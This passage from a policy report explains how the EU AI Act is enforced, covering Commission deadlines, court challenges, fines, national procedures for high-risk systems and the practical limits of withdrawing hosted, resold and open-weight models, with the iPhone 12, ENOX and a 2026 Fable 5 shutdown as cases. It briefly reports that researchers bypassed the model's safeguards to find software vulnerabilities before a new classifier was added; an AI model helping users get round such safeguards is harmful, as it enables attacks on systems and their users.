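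The period for replying starts on the working day after the provider receives the preliminary findings. If a provider received them on Monday 11 January 2027, the earliest deadline would be Monday 1 February. The provider can ask for more time, as it can with an information request. Its written reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

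After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can also ask for access to the Commission's file. It receives every document cited in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Normally, a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the documents on the file unredacted, but they may not share the contents with the provider. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel are not accessible, though the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

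This arrangement protects other companies' secrets but makes it somewhat harder for the provider to defend itself. If the Commission compares the provider's safeguards with a competitor's confidential records, the provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may be unable to see the full comparison. The provider will need outside experts who understand the technology well enough to check the evidence without the engineers' help.

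The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, as when a provider keeps supplying a model after refusing a withdrawal request, the five years start when it ends. An information request, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period. Even with restarts, the limit is ten years, not counting time when a case about the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

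For example, if a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until 1 October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sent another information request about the matter on 1 March 2028, the deadline would move to 1 March 2033. Further requests could extend the deadline, but not beyond 1 October 2036 unless the case went to court.

### Going to court

The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A provider normally has two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

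Judges tend to leave difficult assessments to the Commission. According to a summary on BAILII, a free database of judgments, judges in a 1992 competition case about interim measures reviewed complex economic assessments by checking only whether the Commission had followed the procedure, given reasons, got the facts right and avoided obvious errors and misuse of its powers. They may well treat technical judgements about AI similarly. A provider would then have a better chance of winning by showing that the Commission tested the wrong version of its model than by arguing that the test results were less worrying than officials thought. The courts decide for themselves what the law means, so they would not leave the legal doubts about Article 5(3) to the Commission.

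Judges have more freedom over fines. Under Article 101, they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that challenges one could end up paying more.

A court case can take years, and bringing one does not by itself suspend the challenged decision, as the European Court of Justice's order in *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of The European Communities* (1981) explains. The provider must ask for a suspension separately and show both a *prima facie* case and urgency. Under the Court's *Autexpo v Commission* (1987), urgency means that the provider needs the suspension to avoid serious and irreparable damage to itself.

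Vesterdorf, who decided such applications as a judge, says companies find urgency by far the hardest part to prove. The *prima facie* case is easier, because the company only has to persuade the judge that the decision might be unlawful. Lost sales alone usually don't prove irreparable damage, since money can make up for them later. An AI company would have a better argument if it could show that its customers would move to a competitor and never return. The judge would still weigh this against the danger of leaving the model on sale.

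Such applications sometimes succeed. In *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance suspended interim measures that the Commission had imposed in a competition case. Vesterdorf, who issued the order, warns that restricting how a company uses its intellectual property can change a market irreversibly. A company that had to withdraw its main model could make the same argument.

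### Providers outside the EU

A Commission fine is enforceable throughout the EU, and national courts can help collect it from a company's bank accounts, its property or money its customers owe. This is likely to succeed against the largest AI developers, which have offices and many paying customers in the EU. It may fail against a company that has neither, because courts elsewhere generally do not collect another government's fines.

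A provider based abroad may have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, but the Commission cannot fine that representative, because Article 101 allows fines only against providers. A subsidiary in Dublin or Paris may be a separate company from the provider, and could argue that its money cannot be used to pay its parent's fine. Officials should find out early which company in the group is the provider and which receives payments from EU customers.

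The Commission has five years to collect a fine once the decision is final. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts this period, and the implementing regulation sets no limit on the total time. A company that leaves the EU without paying could therefore still have to pay the fine if it returned many years later.

This threat means little to a developer that gives its model away and never intends to do business in the EU. The maximum fine would probably be €15 million, and the Commission might never collect any of it. Asking the platforms that host the model's files to remove them would probably achieve more.

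## High-risk AI systems: who acts and what they can order

An AI system can be faulty even if the model it uses is sound. Suppose a bank in Madrid uses a hiring tool that a Munich software firm built on a Californian laboratory's model, and the tool marks down every applicant over 50. The fault may lie in the software firm's design, in which case withdrawing the model would needlessly harm the laboratory's other customers. The AI Act has a separate procedure for AI systems, which national authorities mostly run. They can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, whereas the Commission can only request this for a model.

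### Who supervises which system

National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems unless Article 75 gives the job to the AI Office. The July 2026 amendments, whose final text is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the AI Office exclusively responsible for:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group;
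- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

The original Article 75 did not mention corporate groups or platforms, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. An AI lab might therefore have avoided supervision by the AI Office by having a sister company provide its chatbot.

National authorities keep authority over some AI systems even when the same company made both the system and the model. These are AI in products with their own EU safety laws, AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions. These exceptions do not apply to systems in very large platforms and search engines.

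| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A laboratory's chatbot, running on its own model | The AI Office |
| A bank's credit-scoring tool, built on that laboratory's model | The national financial supervisor |
| AI in a surgical robot | The national authority for medical devices |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, but if an employer used one to rank job applicants, the national authority would supervise the employer and work with the AI Office to evaluate the chatbot.

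The financial supervisor would supervise the bank's credit tool even if the bank had trained its own model. But if the laboratory sold banks a finished credit tool, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory, because the exception covers only systems that financial institutions provide. The financial supervisor would still supervise how the banks used the tool. Another national authority would normally supervise the bank's hiring tool, since financial supervisors handle only AI directly connected with financial services.

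The authority that already checks a medical device also checks the AI in it. It follows the procedure in medical-device law instead of the AI Act's, provided that this procedure gives equivalent protection. Under the amendments, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, such as factory robots. The Commission will add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

### What the AI Office can do about a chatbot

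The AI Office has stronger powers over a company's chatbot than over the model inside it. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when they are investigating a system, but not a model. If national law requires a court's permission for a search, the judge can refuse one that is arbitrary or excessive, but can't review whether the investigation is necessary.

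If officials inspecting a chatbot came across evidence about the model, such as records of an unreported incident, they could probably use it. Article 75a lets them use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the model rules. However, they have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, so it could object if their real target was the model. The most useful training records may also be in California, beyond the reach of an EU inspection.

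If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply and impose a fine and daily penalties, which the model rules don't include. It can also have the system withdrawn or recalled, after notifying the national authority for each market affected. For a company that reaches most of its EU customers through its own chatbot, losing the chatbot could be nearly as damaging as losing the model. But the AI Office can use these powers only if the chatbot breaks a rule on AI systems. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen may not break any, even if its model poses a systemic risk.

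The detailed rules on access to the AI Office's file and on time limits in these cases were still in draft on 19 November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

### From a suspicion to an EU-wide ban

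National authorities follow the procedure in Article 79, which begins when an authority has "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The reason may be a complaint, which anyone can make, or a serious-incident report. Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but ten if someone has died and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After receiving a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

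Next, the authority evaluates the system against every requirement that applies to it. For a high-risk system, it can see the documentation and the provider's training and testing data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

If the system breaks the rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the law for that type of product sets a shorter limit. Before making the order, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, as with an Article 93 request.

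If a company does nothing, or too little, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it. The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other states must act against the system in their own markets.

If a state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure violates EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company. Article 81 requires it to decide within six months of the original notification. If it upholds the measure, every member state must take similar action. Otherwise, the first state must lift the measure. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period for objections falls to 30 days and the Commission's deadline to 60 days.

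Suppose that the Munich firm launches a new hiring tool just after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, and the German authority finds that it discriminates against older applicants. The fastest ordinary timetable might be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2028 | The authority sends the firm a draft order |
| 21 March | The authority can issue the order |
| 11 April | The firm's time to comply runs out |
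| 12 April | The authority bans the tool in Germany and notifies the other states |
| 12 July | The period for objections ends |
| 12 October | The Commission's deadline, if there was an objection |

The bank in Madrid could therefore keep using the tool for months after the German ban, unless the Spanish authority acted sooner. An objection on the last possible day would leave the Commission only three months to decide. The Act sets no penalty if the Commission misses the deadline, and the national ban would presumably stay in place until it decided.

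### France and the iPhone 12

France applied a very similar procedure to the iPhone 12 under EU radio-equipment law. Its radio-frequency agency, ANFR, tests phones already on sale, including their specific absorption rate, which measures how quickly the body absorbs radio energy. The limit for a phone held in the hand or carried in a trouser pocket is 4 watts per kilogram. In July 2022, a laboratory measured 5.615 watts per kilogram for the iPhone 12, according to the Commission decision reproduced in Europalov's *Radiodirektivet 2014* (2025), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law.

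Apple replied that the laboratory had clamped the phone still. The phone lowered its power when it detected movement, which was meant to indicate that it was against a body, and the clamp might have prevented this. ANFR answered that Apple's technical file hadn't mentioned a motion sensor. The two then argued for months about how to test the phone. ANFR rejected Apple's first proposal, which used a motor to shake the phone and a one-millimetre gap, because it thought the set-up was artificial. It accepted the second, in which someone pressed the volume button every 20 seconds. The phone failed again in August 2023, at 5.74.

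On 12 September, ANFR ordered Apple to stop selling the phone in France immediately and warned that Apple would have to recall phones already in use if it did not correct them (ANFR, *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12*, 2023). Apple avoided a recall by releasing a software update on 25 October, and ANFR lifted the ban in mainland France the next day (ANFR, *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in mainland France*, 2023). Sales in the overseas departments had to wait for another update and could resume on 15 December (ANFR, *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France*, 2023).

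The disagreement between member states took much longer to settle. France notified its measure on 5 October 2023, and Ireland objected on 24 October. The Irish regulator relied on Apple's documents and test results and had not tested the phone itself. The European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2025/1760 de la Comisión* (2025), cited here in its Spanish version, found the French measure justified. It is dated 19 August 2025, more than 22 months after France's notification, whereas the AI Act would have given the Commission six months.

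During that time, Apple's update worked only in France. The Commission held that a fix counts as corrective action only if it is available and working throughout the EU. Apple's *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* disputes the findings, but the company has since extended the update to all EU countries. Article 79 similarly requires a company to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those outside the country that complained.

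An AI provider could argue, as Apple did, that an authority's test failed to reproduce normal use, and that dispute would be harder to settle than Apple's. ANFR had a numerical limit and a standard test, but nobody has a simple figure for how much a hiring tool may discriminate. Technical standards for high-risk AI are also late, which is one reason legislators postponed the duties. The Commission may therefore struggle to meet its six-month deadline in a hard case.

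### Iceland and the ENOX smartwatch

The ENOX Safe-KID-One was a German children's watch with GPS, a microphone and a speaker. On 1 February 2019, an alert appeared on the EU's notification system for dangerous goods because strangers could call or locate the child wearing the watch (Hunton's *EU Recalls Children's Smartwatch Over Security Concerns*). The app sent data without encryption, and the server gave access to people who hadn't logged in, according to the alert's text in SecurityWeek.

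The alert classed the risk as "serious". The BBC's *Children's smartwatch recalled over data fears* reports that this was believed to be the first recall of a product for failing to protect its users' data. ENOX called the decision excessive and appealed. The watch had passed regulatory tests in Germany but failed tests in Iceland (Pascu, 2019, *Kids’ Smartwatch Pulled off EU Market for Data Privacy Risks*). Iceland isn't in the EU, but it takes part in the single market.

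Pascu's account, in which Iceland raised the alert, fits the system better than news reports that the Commission ordered the recall. National authorities decide what to do about a product and notify the Commission, which circulates the alert so that other countries can check their own markets. An alert can spread quickly because nobody has to settle a dispute first, but it lacks the binding effect of a Commission ruling like the one on the iPhone.

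Authorities will use the same notification system for serious incidents involving high-risk AI. The ENOX case is a useful precedent because the danger came from software and what an attacker could do with it. Under the AI Act too, an authority can act on a risk before anyone has been hurt.

### Wrong labels and unexpected dangers

A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive field such as recruitment. The Act allows this if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. If a firm describes its hiring tool as software for tidying the layout of CVs, but the tool also ranks applicants, the national authority can reclassify it under Article 80 and require the firm to meet the high-risk rules.

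The 15-day ceiling doesn't apply to that first order, so the authority can allow more time for work such as a risk assessment. If the firm misses its deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can then take the provisional measures in Article 79. A firm that deliberately misclassified its system to avoid the rules can be fined even if it later complies. Authorities can look for suspicious cases in an EU database where providers must register systems they have exempted in this way.

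Article 82 covers a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. For example, a triage tool might pass all its required tests and then give bad advice about a new disease. After consulting the bodies that protect fundamental rights, the authority can require the company to remove the risk within a set period. It must inform the other member states and the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified. Article 82 sets no fixed deadline for that decision, unlike Article 81.

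A provider that has broken no rule could cite Article 82 to argue that the Commission cannot withdraw its model, since legislators expressly allowed action against compliant high-risk systems and wrote nothing similar for models. But Article 79 permits an order against a system only after an authority finds a breach, so systems needed Article 82 to cover cases without one. The Commission could reply, with good reason, that models need no such provision because Article 93 does not make a breach a condition for withdrawal.

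Some failures are only formal, such as a missing CE mark or declaration of conformity. Under Article 83, the authority first asks the provider to fix them. If the problem persists, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

### What a provider must do by itself

Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to act immediately, without waiting for an order, if it has reason to think that the system breaks the rules. Depending on the problem, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the market surveillance authority.

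This duty could be more effective than official checks, because the provider sees complaints and error logs long before an authority does. The Munich firm might notice in its figures that applicants over 50 almost never reach an interview. Under Article 20, it would have to deal with the problem at once, without the months of hearings and objections in the timetable above. The weakness is that the firm judges its own product and could lose customers if it orders a recall. If an authority later found the same figures in the firm's records, it would have good evidence that the firm had ignored its duty.

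The rules for general-purpose AI models contain no equivalent duty to withdraw a model, but withdrawal may sometimes be the only adequate way to meet the Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks.

### What authorities can enforce now

Much of this procedure will have little use until the high-risk duties begin, in December 2027 at the earliest. The postponement covers both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the duties, including Article 20. If a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants today, an authority can't order its withdrawal for breaking the high-risk rules. Victims would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. General market surveillance law gives authorities some further powers over products that endanger health or safety, but these help little against an unfair hiring tool.

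Article 79 also covers prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, and authorities can already use it against them. Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring and emotion recognition at work. A ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

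The new ban covers apps designed to produce such images. It also covers providers whose systems can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A national authority could act against a small "nudification" app, while the AI Office would deal with a laboratory's general chatbot that had the same fault. If states disagreed over the app, the shorter deadlines for prohibited practices would apply.

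### Systems already on the market

Many systems will remain exempt even after the high-risk duties begin. Article 111(2) exempts a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The prohibitions still apply to these systems, and those intended for public authorities must comply with the high-risk duties by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

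The exemption covers a type of system as well as the copies customers already have. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council text, a provider that lawfully supplied one unit before the date can keep supplying others of the same type and model. The Munich firm could sell one copy of a tool on 1 December 2027 and keep selling the unchanged tool for years without meeting the new requirements.

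This exemption gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them. Many AI products change too often to keep the exemption for long, but nobody has yet established which updates count as significant. Replacing the underlying model with a much more capable one probably would, since it could change most of what the tool does. If the Commission had the Californian laboratory's model withdrawn, the firm would need a replacement and might lose its exemption through no fault of its own.

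### Which countries have authorities in place

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and many missed the deadline. By 17 June 2026, nine had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess products before sale. Another 12 had only partly done so, and six had designated neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight states in April, and three of those appointments were not yet final.

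*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a later survey, gives a better impression. It identified 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by 1 September, and named Bulgaria and Iceland as countries without a defined structure. Some of the improvement may be real, but the survey also includes authorities that do not yet appear on the Commission's lists. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark still had no designated supervisor on 6 August. Either Denmark designated one later that month or the survey used a looser test.

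These counts are also weak evidence of whether an authority can do the work. About two-thirds of the countries in the survey have divided the job among existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and telecoms. People who understand lending then oversee credit tools, but each regulator must have or borrow AI expertise.

Gaps in one country affect the others, because an EU-wide ban depends on every state enforcing it in its own market. A state without a contact point will also find it harder to involve the AI Office, since requests to investigate a laboratory's own system have to go through a contact point.

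### When the model is the problem

An order under Article 79 applies to one AI system. If an authority bans a nudification app, the company that supplied the model behind it can keep selling the model, and another developer can use it to build a similar app. National authorities can't stop this by withdrawing the model, because only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models.

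The limit makes sense when the fault lies in the product. A bank's credit tool might be unfair because of the bank's own lending records, while hundreds of other firms may use the same model without trouble. The limit works badly when the model causes the fault, because authorities in different countries could spend years banning one product after another.

An authority should therefore try to find out whether the fault comes from the model or the product. It could run the same tests on other products built on the model, and ask the provider of the faulty product to try a different model. If the fault appears in all the products and disappears with the new model, the authority has good evidence that the original model is the cause. If the fault remains after the switch, an order against the product is probably enough.

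The authority may need information that only the model's developer has, such as how it tested the model for bias. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get this information and can't complete its investigation of a high-risk system without it, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

To have the model itself restricted or withdrawn, the authority can ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers over models, which range from information requests and evaluations to the measures in Article 93. The authority has to show that this is necessary and proportionate to help it do its own job. A good request would include test results from several products and explain why acting against each one separately would fail.

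The Commission can decline a national authority's request about a model, and the Act sets no deadline for its answer. The authority can only keep pressing the Commission, though it can ban the dangerous product in its own country while it waits. If the authority instead asks the AI Office to investigate a system that the Office supervises, such as a laboratory's own chatbot, the Office has four months to agree to act or explain why it won't.

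## Carrying out a withdrawal or recall once copies are in use

The AI Act gives little guidance on how to carry out a withdrawal or recall once a provider has agreed to one for its model. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems. Even if the definitions extend to models by analogy, it is unclear how much a provider has to achieve and which users a recall covers.

### What the words would mean for a model

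The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, both cover any measure "aiming" at a result. A provider that asks everyone who downloaded its model to delete it has therefore arguably carried out a recall, even if hardly anyone complies. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request, but it would struggle to fine one because users kept their copies. It would do better to request specific steps, such as closing a download page by Friday and writing to all registered users by Monday.

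The definition of recall covers systems supplied to *deployers*. Models often go first to downstream providers, which build them into products, so a recall that left out these firms would miss many copies. A court would probably interpret the definition to include them. It might not include a student who keeps the weights on a laptop for private use, because private users are not deployers.

The line between withdrawal and recall is unclear for a *hosted model*, which runs on servers the provider controls, because its customers have no copy of it. On one reading, the provider supplies the model afresh each time it answers a question, so a withdrawal ends everyone's access. On another, the provider supplied the model when the customer signed up, so a withdrawal only keeps out new customers and the Commission needs a recall to cut off existing ones. The first reading is better, because the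 Act defines making available as supply for "distribution or use", and a provider that answers a question today is supplying the model for use today. The Commission should still avoid the dispute by stating which customers lose access and when.

Suppose that the Californian laboratory from the earlier examples offers one model in four ways. People use it through the laboratory's own app and programming interface, a cloud company resells access to it, the Munich firm builds it into its hiring tool, and anyone can download the weights. The three measures would have these effects:

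| Channel | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's app and interface | Some users, functions or regions lose access | All EU customers lose access | Little remains to be done |
| The cloud company | The same limits apply to its customers | It stops offering the model in the EU | It also deletes its copy |
| The Munich firm's tool | The tool loses some functions | The firm stops selling the tool with this model inside | The firm updates or disables installed copies |
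| Downloaded weights | New users must identify themselves | The official download page closes | The laboratory asks holders to delete their copies |

### Switching off a hosted model

The United States provided a well-documented example in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a small group of security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies then called senior officials about Fable, and officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull it.

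At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received an export-control order covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using them. The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

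Willison (2026) measured how long this took for one customer. He ran a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute through Anthropic's programming interface. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other customers may have lost access later, but Amazon and GitHub also announced that they were cutting off the model that evening.

A provider could presumably act as quickly for the Commission. Most of the delay in the EU would come before the request, while the provider responds to a draft.

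Shutting down a hosted model is also easy to reverse, because the provider still has the weights. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after a suspension that *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts as 19 days. An urgent withdrawal is easier to justify when it can be reversed if it proves mistaken. But a shutdown does not undo what the model has already produced, so a working attack program it wrote a month earlier would still work.

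Officials could check a withdrawal much as Willison did, by sending regular requests from ordinary paid accounts in several member states. A failed request shows only that the model's name no longer works, and the laboratory might still be running the same weights under another name. To detect this, officials could save the model's answers to a set of unusual questions before the shutdown and put the same questions to its replacement. If the answers looked suspiciously alike, the AI Office could ask for records or evaluate the new model.

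Some records of a model's use may soon be deleted. When GitHub (2026) introduced Fable, it told customers that Anthropic would keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days. To check whether Europeans were still using such a model after the withdrawal deadline, an official would have to request these records within a month or rely on billing records. The scope article of the Commission's implementing regulation, on EUR-Lex, does not cover how a provider should prove that it has withdrawn a model.

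### Blocking only the EU

The US government ordered a restriction, and Anthropic had to turn it into a worldwide shutdown because it could not tell which users the order covered. The Commission should therefore ask early whether a provider can separate the users a restriction would cover from everyone else.

Location is easier to check than nationality. A provider can block access from the EU by checking a customer's internet address, billing address and account details. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian data protection authority, while people elsewhere continued to use it.

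Some users will get round such a block. A person in Lyon can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in New York, and a French company might send its questions through an American subsidiary. A provider that has taken reasonable steps to exclude these users could argue that it no longer supplies the model in the EU. The Commission could reply that blocking internet addresses alone is not a reasonable step if the provider still invoices customers in the EU.

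Software that runs outside the EU is a bigger gap. If the Canadian firm's design tool calls the model from a server in Toronto, the laboratory sees a Canadian customer, even if all the tool's users are in France. The model still counts as being on the EU market, so the laboratory should also be asked to tell its business customers that they can't use the model in products for the EU.

Even a perfect regional block protects Europeans only from some dangers. If a model gives bad medical advice, blocking it in the EU keeps that advice away from patients there. But if a model helps people attack hospital computers, someone outside the EU can still use it against a hospital in Lyon, and the Commission can't require a provider to withdraw a model worldwide. Better safeguards might protect Europeans from dangers like this more than a withdrawal would, because a provider would probably add them for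 all its users. The Commission must evaluate the model before asking for these safeguards.

Fable's return is an example. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests to the model. The filter blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

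Anthropic also found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, taking Fable offline deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but officials can easily repeat such a test, and the Commission would be wise to do so before asking for a withdrawal. Withdrawing one model would be hard to defend if five others on the EU market had the same capability.

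A restriction is easier to carry out when the provider already knows its users. Mythos 5 had only a few approved partners, and the US government let a group of American organisations regain access on 26 June, before Fable became generally available again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the model's rollout. Limiting a model to vetted partners after millions of people have started using it would be much more disruptive.

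### Notice for customers

Companies often retire AI models, usually with notice. On 31 July 2026, GitHub announced that it would remove six models from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September, and named a replacement for each. Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep one of the six. A supplier can therefore retire a model for most customers while keeping it running for a few, which would help if the Commission wanted to give hospitals more time to switch than advertisers.

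Amazon's customers got a few hours' notice in June 2026, but normal notice periods can be much longer. *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest date for retiring the model and promises a "legacy period" of at least six months.

The harm from that shutdown was probably limited, because Fable had been available to customers for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. Willison's error message named the one to use instead. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would be more disruptive. The Munich firm could perhaps connect its hiring tool to another model in an afternoon, but it would then have to check whether the new model treated older applicants fairly, which could take weeks.

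Cornelißen advises developers to design their software so that they can change models by editing a setting. He also suggests treating the loss of a model in the EU as a separate project risk and rehearsing a switch to another provider at least once. Firms that follow this advice will suffer less from a withdrawal, and their preparations will weaken a provider's argument that a withdrawal would be disproportionate.

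### The cloud company

Many businesses get their AI models from a cloud company instead of the developer. Amazon, for example, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable and Mythos for "all users in all regions", according to the copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* confirms the wording. The notice appeared about half an hour before Willison lost access through Anthropic itself, so using a reseller does not seem to have added much delay.

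Amazon acted because Anthropic asked it to. The Commission would also have to rely on the provider to ask the cloud company, because Article 93 lets it send a request to the provider but not to a reseller. The cloud company is also not a "distributor", a term the Act uses only for companies that supply AI systems. If the cloud company refused to cooperate, the provider would have to enforce its contract.

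For an open-weight model, there may be no contract to enforce. A cloud company can download the weights and sell access to the model under the public licence without contacting the laboratory or becoming the model's provider. Even if the laboratory complied fully with a withdrawal request, the cloud company could keep selling access to the same European customers, and Article 93 gives the Commission no way to stop the cloud company.

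For a withdrawal, the cloud company only has to stop offering the model, while for a recall it would also have to delete the weights from its servers or return them. The June interruption was a suspension. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working on Amazon's service again by 1 July, the day after the US government lifted the controls.

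Officials could ask the laboratory for a list of its resellers and copies of its instructions to them, then try to use the model in each reseller's European regions. This would not reveal copies that customers run on their own servers. The laboratory would need those customers to confirm in writing that they had deleted their copies, and it would need a contractual right to inspect the servers if it doubted a customer's confirmation.

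### Software built on the model

On 12 June, GitHub suspended Fable in all of the many products that offered it, including a website, phone apps and several programs for writing code. It could do this in a day because the products sent each request over the internet to a model running elsewhere and held no copy themselves.

Removing a model takes much longer if the product contains the model's weights. If the Munich firm supplied its hiring tool as a program that customers installed, the firm would have to write an update without the model, and each customer would have to install that update. Some companies block automatic updates, and some keep sensitive software off the internet, so a few copies could remain in use for years.

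The Commission cannot send the Munich firm an Article 93 request, because the firm is the provider of the hiring tool, not the model. The laboratory may be able to end the firm's licence. Otherwise, a national authority would have to act against the hiring tool and show that the tool itself broke a rule or presented a risk that the Act covers. The Act does not make a product unlawful merely because it contains a model that the Commission has asked someone else to withdraw.

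If the authority does have grounds, then unlike the Commission it can address its order to the relevant *operator*, a term that includes deployers and distributors as well as providers. If the Munich firm had gone bankrupt, for example, the authority could address the order to the bank in Madrid that was still using the tool.

To find the affected products, officials could start with the laboratory, which should know at least some of the downstream providers because it normally has to give them information about the model. Most developers of open-weight models without systemic risk have no such duty and may not know who uses their models. Officials could then ask each firm they identify which version of its product no longer contains the model, and test a copy of that version.

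### Downloaded weights

The laboratory could delete its download page within minutes. This would stop new users from getting the model there, but it would not affect anyone who already had the file. The weights run on the user's own computer without an internet connection, so the laboratory cannot turn them off.

Copies also multiply quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, reported that developers had put more than 500 derivative models on the platform. People had downloaded these 2.5 million times, about five times as often as the original. Closing the official page at that point would therefore have left most of the supply available. The figures do not show how many copies existed, because one person or program may download a file many times.

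Withdrawing an open-weight model can be too late even after a day. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released one called WizardLM-2 and soon removed it because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. The news site 404 Media reported that users had already saved copies and put them back online. Conditions for this withdrawal were close to ideal, since Microsoft wanted to remove the model and no authority had to persuade it.

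The laboratory usually can't solve the problem by revoking the model's licence. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence counts as free and open-source under the AI Act only if it lets users share the model, and users can release modified versions under their own terms. Some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, state that they are irrevocable, so people who share a model under one of them after a recall may still have the laboratory's permission to do so.

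A recall would therefore rely mostly on users' cooperation. The developer could publish a warning, offer a safer version and write to the users it knew. The guidelines allow a developer to verify users' identities before a download without losing the Act's exemptions for open-source models, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly. This would give the developer a list of people to contact, but the list would not include anyone who got the file from someone else.

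Hospitals, universities and banks would probably respond to such a warning, because they have lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect, but people using the model to write malicious software would not. A recall of open weights can therefore be worthwhile if the model is unreliable, for instance because it miscalculates drug doses. It achieves far less against deliberate misuse, because the people who delete their copies are the least likely to cause harm.

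Officials would also find it hard to measure how well a withdrawal or recall had worked. They could search the main hosting sites for the model's name and compare files with the original using a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. But any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Many users *quantise* a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer, and others merge it with another model. Officials would have to test these versions to see whether they behaved like the original, and they could not test private copies.

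### Whether the law reaches hosts

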